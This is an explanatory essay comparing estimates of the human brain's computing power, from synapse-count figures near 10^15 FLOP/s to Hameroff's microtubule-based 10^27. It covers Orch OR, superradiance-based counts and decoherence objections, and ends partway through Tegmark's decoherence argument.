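# Computation inside cells and the hardware needed to match the human brain

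## How the brain's computing power is estimated

Researchers estimate the human brain's computing power to judge how large a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Their estimates differ by a factor of about a trillion because they disagree about which physical events in the brain count as computing. Those who count the signals that pass between nerve cells get roughly 10^15 operations per second. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist who argues that nerve cells also compute internally, counts switching proteins inside each cell and gets about 10^27. Most published estimates are variations on the lower figure, so this section starts with it.

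### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron has a cell body, dendrites (the branches on which most signals arrive) and an axon, a long fibre that carries signals away. The cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, typically about −70 millivolts. When incoming signals raise that voltage to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon. At the far end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it triggers the release of chemicals that cross a gap of about 20 nanometres and slightly raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of this change is called the synapse's weight.

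Engineers often rate computers in FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. One such operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format much like scientific notation. The Nvidia V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs around 10^14 FLOP/s. Estimating the brain's computing power in FLOP/s means estimating how much arithmetic would be enough to achieve what the brain achieves, given the right software. It doesn't require assuming that neurons do this kind of arithmetic. FLOP/s also don't measure memory or the speed at which data moves around a machine, and either can limit a computer's performance before arithmetic does.

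### Counting spikes at synapses

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) works through the standard count in the most detail. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He starts from the principle that a process inside a cell matters to what the brain can do only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets every cell's signalling right can therefore ignore or summarise the rest of the cell's chemistry.

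Most estimates put the number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which implies that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

What remains is the arithmetic that one arriving spike calls for. At its simplest this is a single FLOP: add the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving cell. Great precision seems unnecessary. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would do, where a standard FLOP uses 32. His high end is 100 FLOPs per spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had budgeted 40 for the way a synapse's effect changes over some 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith adds a cushion for whatever else he may have missed, such as complicated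 uses of the randomness with which real synapses release their chemicals. The whole calculation is then:

10^14–10^15 synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOPs per spike = 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s

The estimate depends heavily on whether it counts idle synapses. The budget counts only spikes that arrive, whereas some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With a time step of one millisecond, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of operations per update.

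### Firing, learning and other signals

A model of the brain also has to compute how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes. This may take roughly as much computation as the synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 or more. The model may have to check at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second, whether each neuron fires, while it needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives.

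Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to run several models of neuron firing across 10^11 neurons. The simplest comes from artificial neural networks and applies one simple threshold operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds, for a total of 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many more of the firing patterns of real neurons and takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how ions flow through the membrane, take 120 FLOPs per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are more detailed than necessary and uses their total as his upper limit. His main doubt is that dendrites may do enough computation of their own to push the requirement well above that limit.

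The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. Some of the changes involved are rare. In one study, adult mice lost and formed only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, over two weeks. Other changes happen within milliseconds. In the simplest models, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on its two sides, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Training methods like those of machine learning roughly double the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate scheme by Benna and Fusi, with several interacting variables at each synapse, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

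On this basis, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike for learning, which stays within the range he already had. He also regards learning as one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. Konrad Kording, one of the experts he consulted, suggested that the brain may be tuning its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has considerably more channels than synapses.

Brain cells also signal in other ways. Carlsmith accepts that some of these matter, and asks only whether they would add much to the computing power needed. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would less than double the total if each needed as much computation as a neuron. Neuropeptides, which are larger and slower chemical messengers, are released sparingly, and a nerve ending may need some 400 spikes to release one packet. Direct electrical junctions between neurons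 are harder to dismiss. If a model must update them every millisecond, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to add little computation. Carlsmith guesses that they do add little, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor. He keeps his overall range at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### Why older counts came out higher

Earlier writers used the same multiplication and mostly got higher spike counts. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed 10 impulses per second at each synapse. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 100, and in 1999 Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection. Max Tegmark's 2017 count, which assumed about one spike per second, is at the top of Carlsmith's range for spikes.

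| Count | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Events in the whole brain per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 10^13–10^15 |

Bostrom also credited each signal with about 5 bits, which took his total to roughly 10^17 operations per second.

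Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but that seems far too high for an average. Spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings may have led to overestimates because an electrode tends to pick up active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all. Carlsmith concedes that an average of 10 spikes per second is possible, which would raise the upper end of his estimate of the computing power needed for synapses tenfold, but he thinks 100 is very unlikely.

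### How much confidence the range deserves

Instead of counting synapses, another approach takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up from there. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second would match the edge and motion detection of the retina, the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Carlsmith multiplies this by 1,000 to a million, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, and gets 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

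The retina does more than detect edges and motion, however, and neural networks that predict its spikes need much more computation. Scaled up in the same way, they imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Image classifiers, which Carlsmith compares with the visual cortex, give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though he says one of the correction factors in that estimate is close to a guess. He reads the retina networks as weak evidence that his main range is too low. I would not give them much more weight than he does, since nobody had shown that networks of that size were necessary.

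He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. The second estimate is based partly on arguments about the brain's energy supply. Both are personal degrees of confidence, and he stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample.

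An amount of computing power can be enough to match the brain without being required, a distinction Carlsmith explains with a bridge analogy. In his example, a builder wants to cross a river with a brick bridge but can study only a steel one. She can work out how many bricks would replace all the steel, and that many will be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

Counting parts can greatly overestimate computing power for the same reason. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it delivers. The method can also underestimate computing power if the list of parts omits something that matters.

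### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates show little sign that the range has changed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the literature at 10^15 to 10^17 and adopts 10^16, but warns that there is no canonical answer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This gives about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. The increase appears to allow for less efficient software and is not based on new findings about neurons.

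*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is the outlier. It estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and, by a second method that starts from storage capacity, 6.2 × 10^18. The first range matches the product of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs, and 1,000 to 2,000 cycles per second. The last factor is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the dead time after each spike. Using Carlsmith's average rates instead lowers the product to about 10^13 to 10^15. The higher figure thus comes from the same kind of assumption that inflated the counts of the 1990s, although a machine that updated every neuron at every possible firing moment would need that much computing power.

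### Performance, emulation and consciousness

All these numbers concern task performance, which means producing the right outputs from given inputs, regardless of how the computer does it. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average peer reviewer's.

Emulation is a stricter aim. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model would probably invent something plausible, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or answer that there was none.

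The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends almost entirely on the level of detail. In a 2008 roadmap that Carlsmith cites, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put it at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 for the cell's metabolism, 10^27 for the states of its protein complexes and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. People polled informally at a workshop on the subject favoured a level between the spiking network and the metabolism, though those who attend such workshops are not a neutral sample. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the necessary level of detail as unresolved, and say that memory and the links between processors, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains. The roadmap's 10^27 happens to match Hameroff's figure, but it is an estimate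 of the computing power needed to simulate protein states, whereas his is a claim about how much the proteins themselves compute.

Carlsmith's definition of task performance excludes consciousness, and Zanichelli and colleagues also set it aside. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts the number of "digital minds" by counting AI systems with traits that an observer can check, such as stable goals and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they experience anything. The distinction between consciousness and task performance matters for Hameroff because he and the physicist Roger Penrose hold that consciousness is produced by quantum events in microtubules, the protein tubes whose subunits he counts as switches. Even if they are right, it would not follow that a computer needs 10^27 operations per second to perform a task such as writing a competent peer review.

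Processes inside the cell could still make the standard estimate too low, because it allows only a modest amount of arithmetic for how a neuron turns incoming spikes into outgoing ones. If molecules in the cell carry out a long calculation that changes the outgoing spikes, a model that omits it will get those spikes wrong, and the estimate for each neuron must rise to include the computing power needed to reproduce it.

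## How microtubules lead to a figure of 10^27 operations per second

Hameroff believes that neurons do carry out such a calculation in their microtubules. Biologists know these protein tubes mainly as mechanical parts. Microtubules help give a cell its shape, pull the chromosomes apart during division, act as tracks for the motor proteins that move cargo, and extend the axons and dendrites of a growing neuron. Hameroff adds that the proteins in the tube wall process information as they switch between states, and his figure of 10^27 operations per second is a count of those switches.

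### The structure of a microtubule

Microtubules are made of tubulin, a peanut-shaped protein with two similar halves. *Modelling Microtubules in the Brain as n-qudit Quantum Hopfield Network and Beyond* (Srivastava, Sahni and Satsangi, 2015) gives its size as 4 by 5 by 8 nanometres. Tubulins join end to end in columns, and typically 13 columns side by side form a hollow cylinder 25 nanometres across. Each column is slightly offset from the next, so the wall forms a skewed hexagonal lattice in which every tubulin has six neighbours: one above, one below and two on each side. Microtubules range in length from about 200 nanometres to 25 micrometres. One 10 micrometres long contains 1,250 rings of 13 tubulins, or about 16,000 tubulins in total.

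A tubulin carries more positive charge at one end than at the other, which makes it an electric dipole. Hameroff proposes that the protein can take two or more shapes, each with a different dipole, and that the dipoles of its six neighbours influence which shape it takes. In his account, the shape also depends on weak attractions between electron clouds in a water-repelling pocket inside the protein.

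Anaesthetic gases bind in pockets of this kind, which is how Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, came to the subject. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014), he recalls watching microtubules separate chromosomes as a medical student in the early 1970s and wondering whether they were computers. The doctor who recruited him into anaesthesiology then gave him a 1968 paper reporting that anaesthetics make microtubules disassemble.

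### The tubulin automaton

To find out what a lattice of such switches might do, Hameroff and several physicists simulated one as a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together at each time step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the present states of its neighbours. The best-known example is John Conway's *Game of Life*, where simple rules produce patterns that travel, collide and multiply.

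In 1990, Steen Rasmussen, Hameroff and colleagues published the version that Hameroff usually cites. Each cell in their grid is a tubulin, which can be in one of two states. At every tick, the electrical influence of a tubulin's six neighbours determines its next state. The grid is skewed, so the neighbours sit at different distances and angles and do not all have the same influence. Each tick represents one nanosecond, a billionth of a second.

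Hameroff's 2001 essay *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* shows eight successive ticks for a segment of one tube. Tubulins in the same state form patches, which move along the lattice, meet and give rise to new patterns. In an example from his 2014 article, patterns that wind around the tube combine into a vertical one, and he describes this as a computation. In *Emergent computation in microtubule model networks*, Rasmussen, Karampurwala and colleagues extended the model to parallel microtubules connected by protein bridges. They supposed that calcium and other chemical messengers would bring in signals from the cell's membrane, and they treated the result as an adaptive network.

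These simulations show what a lattice would do if tubulins followed the rule. The two states, the strength of the coupling between neighbours, the links to the membrane and the clock were all built into the model. The cells of a cellular automaton must update in step, so Hameroff and Rasmussen needed something in the living cell that could keep time. They turned to the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who had argued on theoretical grounds that dipoles in a regular arrangement would start to oscillate together if supplied with energy. Fröhlich had been thinking mainly of proteins in the cell membrane. Hameroff says he persuaded Fröhlich, at a meeting in Stuttgart in 1986, that microtubules were good candidates too.

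The motions experimenters had measured in microtubules were far slower than a nanosecond clock. The 2001 essay cites kinks that travel along a microtubule at 15 micrometres per second, or about 2,000 tubulins per second, and vibrations at 100 to 650 cycles per second. A pattern that advanced by one tubulin every nanosecond would pass a billion tubulins per second. The measurements don't support a nanosecond clock, but they don't rule out much faster changes inside single proteins either, because kinks and vibrations involve long stretches of the tube. Laboratory tests would have to establish whether tubulins in a living neuron switch in this way at all.

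### Hameroff's multiplication

With the automaton's clock speed in hand, the count takes one line. Hameroff gave it in 2001:

10^11 neurons × 10^7 tubulins per neuron × 10^9 switches per second = 10^27 operations per second

He set it beside a count for synapses:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses per neuron × 10^3 switches per second = 10^18 operations per second

The microtubule total is a billion times the synaptic total. In these figures, a neuron has a thousand times as many tubulins as synapses, and the remaining factor of a million comes from the switching speed that the modellers chose. At 650 changes per second, the fastest vibration in Hameroff's list, the microtubule total would fall below 10^21.

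Hameroff's figure for synapses, 10^18, is itself high. He presents it as a maximum, with every synapse switching a thousand times a second, whereas Carlsmith's average is 0.1 to 1 times a second. Hameroff's microtubule figure is 10^12 to 10^14 times Carlsmith's count of the spikes that arrive at synapses.

### Why the totals range from 10^25 to 10^28

Hameroff has given several totals. According to Srivastava and colleagues, he and Penrose assumed ten times as many tubulins per neuron in a 2011 article as in 2001, but a switching rate a hundred times lower, which gave 10^26 operations per second. Hameroff used the same factors in an interview for the podcast Skeptiko. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he gave a figure of 10^25 in his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. In 2014 he again gave 10^27, this time assuming a billion tubulins per neuron,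 each switching ten million times a second.

The physicist Jack Tuszynski reached the highest total by a different method. In a workshop lecture, Tuszynski (2006) started with the number of states that one tubulin might have. Each half of the protein has a flexible tail that can stand up or lie down, which gives four combinations. He allowed four more possibilities for the positions of electrons that hop within the protein, and two for its chemical energy, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. With 13 tubulins per ring and 1,250 rings per microtubule, he reached about 100 kilobytes per microtubule, a gigabyte per neuron and 10^19 bytes for a brain of ten billion neurons. He concluded that if all of this changes every nanosecond, the brain performs 10^28 FLOP/s.

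Tuszynski called this a back-of-the-envelope computation, and his figure of 100 kilobytes looks like the result of multiplying by 32 where he should have multiplied by 5. Thirty-two states amount to five bits of information, because 2^5 = 32, so 16,250 tubulins hold about 10 kilobytes, the figure Srivastava and colleagues give for the same microtubule. The error makes little difference to the total, since he also used ten billion neurons where most writers use a hundred billion. A larger assumption is that one change in one byte is equivalent to one floating point operation.

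| Source | Neurons | Units per neuron | Changes per unit per second | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff's 2001 essay | 10^11 | 10^7 tubulins | 10^9 | 10^27 |
| Tuszynski | 10^10 | 10^9 bytes | 10^9 | 10^28 |
| Hameroff's 2009 talk, in The New Atlantis | not reported | not reported | not reported | 10^25 |
| Penrose and Hameroff 2011, in Srivastava and colleagues | 10^11 | 10^8 tubulins | 10^7 | 10^26 |
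| Hameroff (2014) | 10^11 | 10^9 tubulins | 10^7 | 10^27 |

Carlsmith's review of earlier estimates gives a figure of 10^21 for Tuszynski's lecture, which is probably a mistake. The lecture itself gives 10^28, as does Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

Hameroff's totals for 2001 and 2014 agree only because the estimated number of tubulins rose a hundredfold while the estimated switching rate fell a hundredfold. Combining the two lower estimates would give 10^25 operations per second, and combining the two higher ones would give 10^29.

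The number of tubulins is easier to check than the switching rate, because anatomists can measure how much microtubule a neuron contains. At 13 tubulins for every 8 nanometres of microtubule, 10^7 tubulins would make about 6 millimetres and 10^9 would make about 60 centimetres. There is no comparable measurement for checking the switching rate. Hameroff has used both a billion per second and ten million per second for the same process, and the slow vibrations he cites would lower the rate by several more orders of magnitude.

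### Switches and useful operations

All of these totals count every change of state as an operation. An operation in a computer is a step in a procedure and contributes to a result, but a protein can change shape without contributing to anything, as proteins in every cell constantly do when heat jostles them. The multiplication also assumes that every tubulin switches at every tick, although many units in an automaton may keep the same state from one tick to the next. In Carlsmith's chip example, counting parts overstated the useful arithmetic by a factor of about 200,000, and nobody knows the corresponding factor for a microtubule.

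Even some supporters of the idea imply a lower count. *Theory of Brain Function, Quantum Mechanics and Superstrings* (Nanopoulos, 1995) describes the microtubule as carrying an error-correcting code with 64 words, each 13 units long. Such a code uses most of its capacity for redundancy, so the message can be recovered even if a few units are wrong. Sixty-four words amount to 6 bits per ring of 13 tubulins, less than half of what one bit per tubulin would give and less than a tenth of what Tuszynski's 32 states would give.

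After hearing Hameroff speak, the reporter for The New Atlantis objected more generally that a task that takes one computer a single step may take another thousands, so a number of "operations" means little unless we know what one operation is. In Hameroff's figure, one operation is one update of one tubulin. An ordinary computer running the 1990 automaton would need perhaps ten arithmetic steps for each update, to combine the influences of six neighbours and compare the result with a threshold. Simulating every update would then take around 10^28 FLOP/s.

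### Kurian's count of light emissions

A newer estimate, in Philip Kurian's *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025), counts emissions of ultraviolet light by protein fibres instead of changes of shape. Physicists have studied such emissions in the laboratory. Microtubules hold large, regular arrays of tryptophan, a component of many proteins that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits it. When n of these molecules share a single photon, they can release it up to n times faster than one molecule would, an effect known as superradiance. Kurian, a physicist at Howard University, and colleagues had earlier reported signs of superradiance in microtubules at room temperature, based on measurements of the proportion of absorbed light that the proteins re-emitted.

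He takes the lifetime of the fastest such state as the time for one operation. If the state lasts for a time τ, a bundle of fibres can perform at most 1/τ operations per second, or about 10^13. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025), which Kurian co-wrote, applies the same method to a slime mould by multiplying 1/τ by the number of fibre bundles in its body.

Kurian then compares this speed with a theoretical limit, the Margolus–Levitin theorem. The theorem gives the shortest time in which a physical system with average energy E can move from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it:

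τ ≥ πħ / 2E, so the maximum rate is 2E / πħ

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the energy is measured from the system's lowest state. A photon of this ultraviolet light has an energy of about 4.4 electronvolts, for which Kurian gives a limit of roughly 10^15 operations per second. The fibre bundles come within a factor of 100 of that limit. The theorem limits how fast a state can change, and it applies to a rock as much as to a computer, so coming close to the limit is not evidence that a fibre is computing.

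To get from one bundle to all life, Kurian divides the carbon in the Earth's eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) by one nanogram per cell and allows 100 fibres per cell. At 10^13 operations per second each, the total is about 10^41 per second. He estimates that eukaryotes have performed no more than about 10^60 operations over the history of the Earth. He calls the rate conservative, but it assumes that every fibre works at top speed all the time. He gives no separate total for the human brain. With one bundle for each of 10^11 neurons, as in his calculation of heat, his figures imply about 10^24 operations per second. He calculates that this could take up to 10^5 watts, thousands of times what a brain uses.

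Lloyd and Reilly (2025), two researchers at MIT, tried to verify Kurian's results and got very different numbers. Their paper in *Natural Intelligence* defines a "bio-op" as a molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. They estimate from the energy that living things capture that all life performs 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second and has performed 10^50 to 10^52 over its history. This historical total is at least eight orders of magnitude below Kurian's 10^60. They attribute his higher figure to the assumption that the entire mass of living things, converted to energy, goes into computation. In his published paper, however, the figure comes from the count of fibres.

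Lloyd and Reilly also show how much the definition matters for a single brain. Counting each molecule of neurotransmitter that a synapse releases or binds, they get 10^19 operations per second:

10^11 neurons × 10 spikes per second × 10^3 synapses × 10^4 molecules = 10^19

Counting the firing of whole neurons or synapses instead gives 10^15 to 10^18, and counting only the information in the spikes gives a few times 10^12. These totals are for the same brain doing the same things, so I would read 10^27 as a count of events that might happen. I would treat it as a measure of computing only if someone shows that the events have a function in the cell.

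### The challenge to AI forecasters

Hameroff has used the figure mainly against people who predict when computers will match the brain. In his telling, AI researchers multiplied 100 billion neurons by a thousand synapses and a hundred signals per second, got 10^16, and expected a computer that fast to do whatever a brain does, including being conscious. He replied that each neuron performs about 10^16 operations per second. In Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he described this as pushing the goalpost far into the future. He also told AI researchers to "simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain", since this single-celled animal swims and finds food though it has no synapses.

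A target of 10^27 operations per second is eleven orders of magnitude higher than one of 10^16. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the type of computer. At that pace, the extra hardware would take roughly 40 to 70 years to become affordable.

Kurian's own comparison uses a much larger target, the number of operations performed by all life in the history of the Earth. He estimates that the world's computers will have performed that many in about 160 years, starting from a deliberately generous 10^36 operations in the past two years and assuming that the number doubles every two years. For quantum computers, he assumes far faster growth and gets about 14 years from the point at which they have effective error correction. Neither estimate is relevant to when a machine could do a person's job.

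Hameroff's challenge bears on the hardware needed to match the brain only if the switching in microtubules changes the signals that neurons send, and does so in ways that a much smaller calculation couldn't reproduce.

### Orch OR and the limits of hardware

Hameroff came to think that more computation was not enough. He had once been closer to the AI researchers than his later arguments suggest. Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, notes that Hameroff's 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* ended with a vision of human consciousness downloaded into large arrays of microtubules. Then someone asked him how this computation, if real, would explain feelings such as love or pain. Hameroff writes that he had no answer. On the same person's advice, he read *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), in which Roger Penrose argues that consciousness is more than computation. He met Penrose in Oxford in 1992.

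Penrose had a proposed mechanism for consciousness but no place for it in the brain. His starting point was superposition, the condition in which a quantum object is in two or more states at once, for example in two positions. In his view, each position corresponds to a different curvature of space-time, and nature can't sustain the conflict for long. The superposition collapses into a single state after a time

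τ = ħ / E_G

where E_G is the gravitational energy of the separation between the two versions of the object. The larger E_G is, the sooner the collapse comes. Penrose called this objective reduction, because it needs no observer. He proposed that each such collapse is a moment of experience and that its outcome is neither random nor the product of an algorithm.

Hameroff proposed microtubules as the location. In his and Penrose's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), tubulins enter superpositions of their two shapes and compute as quantum bits until they collapse. Signals from synapses "orchestrate" this process through proteins attached to the microtubules, and the states selected by the collapse influence whether the neuron fires. To estimate the scale, Hameroff and Penrose set τ to 25 milliseconds, the period of a 40-cycle-per-second brain rhythm that some researchers link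 with consciousness. The formula then gave about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. With 10^9 tubulins per neuron and one in a thousand taking part, a conscious moment would involve about 20,000 neurons. The tubulin count is uncertain, however, and Hameroff's 2001 value of 10^7 per neuron would raise the number of neurons to two million. The theory also requires superpositions to last for milliseconds in warm tissue, which many physicists think is impossible.

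The figure of 10^27 doesn't depend on quantum effects. Hameroff told Skeptiko that he had reached his total before bringing them in, and Tuszynski said that classical physics alone gave the neuron more than enough computing power. A person could therefore accept the figure and reject Orch OR, or the reverse.

The two ideas also have different consequences for AI. If only the count is right, a computer that matches the brain needs much more hardware, which engineers may eventually build. Orch OR implies that an ordinary computer would remain unconscious at any speed. The 2001 essay says that computation in microtubules would not explain conscious experience either, and that "something more is required", so a machine with 10^27 FLOP/s would not answer Hameroff's main objection.

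Penrose's part of the theory also concerns task performance. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues from this that human mathematicians can understand things that no algorithm could establish. If he were right, no number of FLOP/s would let a conventional computer do everything the human brain can do. Srivastava and colleagues build on Orch OR and call it one of the most promising quantum theories of consciousness, but they say that this part of the argument has not been established.

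## Whether microtubules in living neurons process information

Hameroff's count would raise the computing power needed to match a brain only if four things were true of living neurons. Tubulins would have to change state about as often as he assumes. Each change would have to depend on neighbouring tubulins in some regular way, or it would just be noise. Signals arriving at synapses would have to set the starting states, and the resulting pattern would have to alter the spikes that the neuron sends. If tubulins switched more slowly, the count would only be smaller. If any of the other three conditions failed, a model of the brain could leave out the switching.

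Much of the recent laboratory work is about other questions, such as how microtubules interact with light and whether anaesthetics act on them. Concluding from those results that microtubules compute requires a further argument.

### How often tubulin switches

Advocates of the idea have proposed switching rates from ten million to a trillion per second. Hameroff's 2014 figure is at the slow end. In *Quantum Brain?*, Mershin, Nanopoulos and Skoulakis say a spontaneous change of shape takes about 10^-11 seconds, which would allow up to 100 billion changes per second. They describe electrons in the protein's water-repelling pocket shifting from one half of the tubulin towards the other, while its electric dipole turns by 29 degrees. They don't describe a measurement of the time. In *Information Processing in Brain Microtubules*, Faber, Portugal and Rosa calculate from their equations that information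 is transmitted best at 10^12 changes per second, but they did not observe this rate.

Small groups of atoms in a protein move within picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while larger rearrangements often take microseconds or longer. To work as a switch, a tubulin needs at least two shapes that last until the next update, and its neighbours must respond differently to each, so vibration alone is not enough.

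Advocates most often cite measurements from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which reported that microtubules resonate at kilohertz, megahertz, gigahertz and terahertz frequencies. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that Penrose and Hameroff drew on these results in 2014 when they adopted a rate of ten million events per second. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) is sympathetic to the idea of quantum effects in microtubules but notes that the electrical measurements come largely from a single group and have not yet been independently replicated.

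Even if other laboratories confirm the resonances, that would show only that charges in the tube move readily at certain frequencies, not that individual tubulins settle into one of two states. And if all the tubulins in a tube oscillate in step, the state of one reveals the state of the rest, so their movements carry far less information than they would if each tubulin switched independently.

### Whether tubulins influence their neighbours

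Faber and colleagues treat the microtubule as a lattice of dipoles whose order depends on temperature. At about 200 kelvin all the dipoles point the same way, and at about 400 kelvin they point at random. Between these temperatures, the lattice breaks up into patches with different alignments, and one theoretical estimate puts this transition near 300 kelvin, close to body temperature. The lattice can store the most information when it is patchy. Each patch affects others through its electric field, which the researchers treat as a communication channel.

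The result depends on the model's assumption that the space near the tubulins has the electrical properties of a vacuum. Water can weaken electric fields by a factor of about 80, and dissolved ions weaken them further. The ions gather around any exposed charge on a microtubule and largely cancel its field within about a nanometre, as Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski explain in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002).

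Adjacent tubulins touch, so ions can't fully separate them, and a rough calculation gives the strength of their influence on each other. Hagan and colleagues cite a computer model in which tubulin, without its flexible tail, has a dipole of 1,714 debye (the usual unit for molecules). Only about a fifth of this lies along the tube. For two dipoles placed end to end, the energy of interaction is:

U = 2p² / (4πε₀εr³)

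Here p is the strength of each dipole along the tube, r is the distance between them, ε₀ is a constant of nature and ε is the factor by which the material around them weakens the field. With r = 8 nanometres and ε = 10, the energy is about 4 × 10^-21 joules, almost exactly the energy of random thermal motion at body temperature. If ε is 80, as in water, the interaction is about an eighth as strong.

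A neighbour could therefore bias a tubulin's state, but heat would often override that influence. In the 1990 automaton, by contrast, a tubulin's six neighbours determine its next state at every tick. A lattice of unreliable switches can still compute if many of them do the same job and their errors average out, but it then performs far fewer useful operations than it has switches.

### How long a quantum superposition could last

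Orch OR requires tubulins to stay in superposition long enough to compute, which the count of switches does not. The main physical objection is decoherence. If a nearby ion moves differently depending on which of two states an object is in, the ion's motion records that state. The two states then stop interfering, and a quantum computation that relies on the interference fails.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how soon this would happen. For a microtubule, he considered a kink, a place where the dipoles along the tube change from pointing one way to pointing the other, and supposed that it was in two positions at once. The pull of a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition after a time

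τ ~ a³√(mkT) / (Ngq²s)

where a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, N is the number of elementary charges in the superposition, g is the constant in Coulomb's law, q is the charge of one electron and s is the distance between the two positions. He took N to be about 1,000, from calcium ions bound to the tube, and set both distances at roughly the tube's width of 24 nanometres. The result was about 10^-13 seconds.

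A kink needs about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to run along even a short microtubule, and thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Tegmark's estimate of the decoherence time for microtubules leaves out collisions with water and the effects of all but the nearest ion, which would shorten it further. He also considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, with a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once, and found that it would decohere within 10^-19 seconds.

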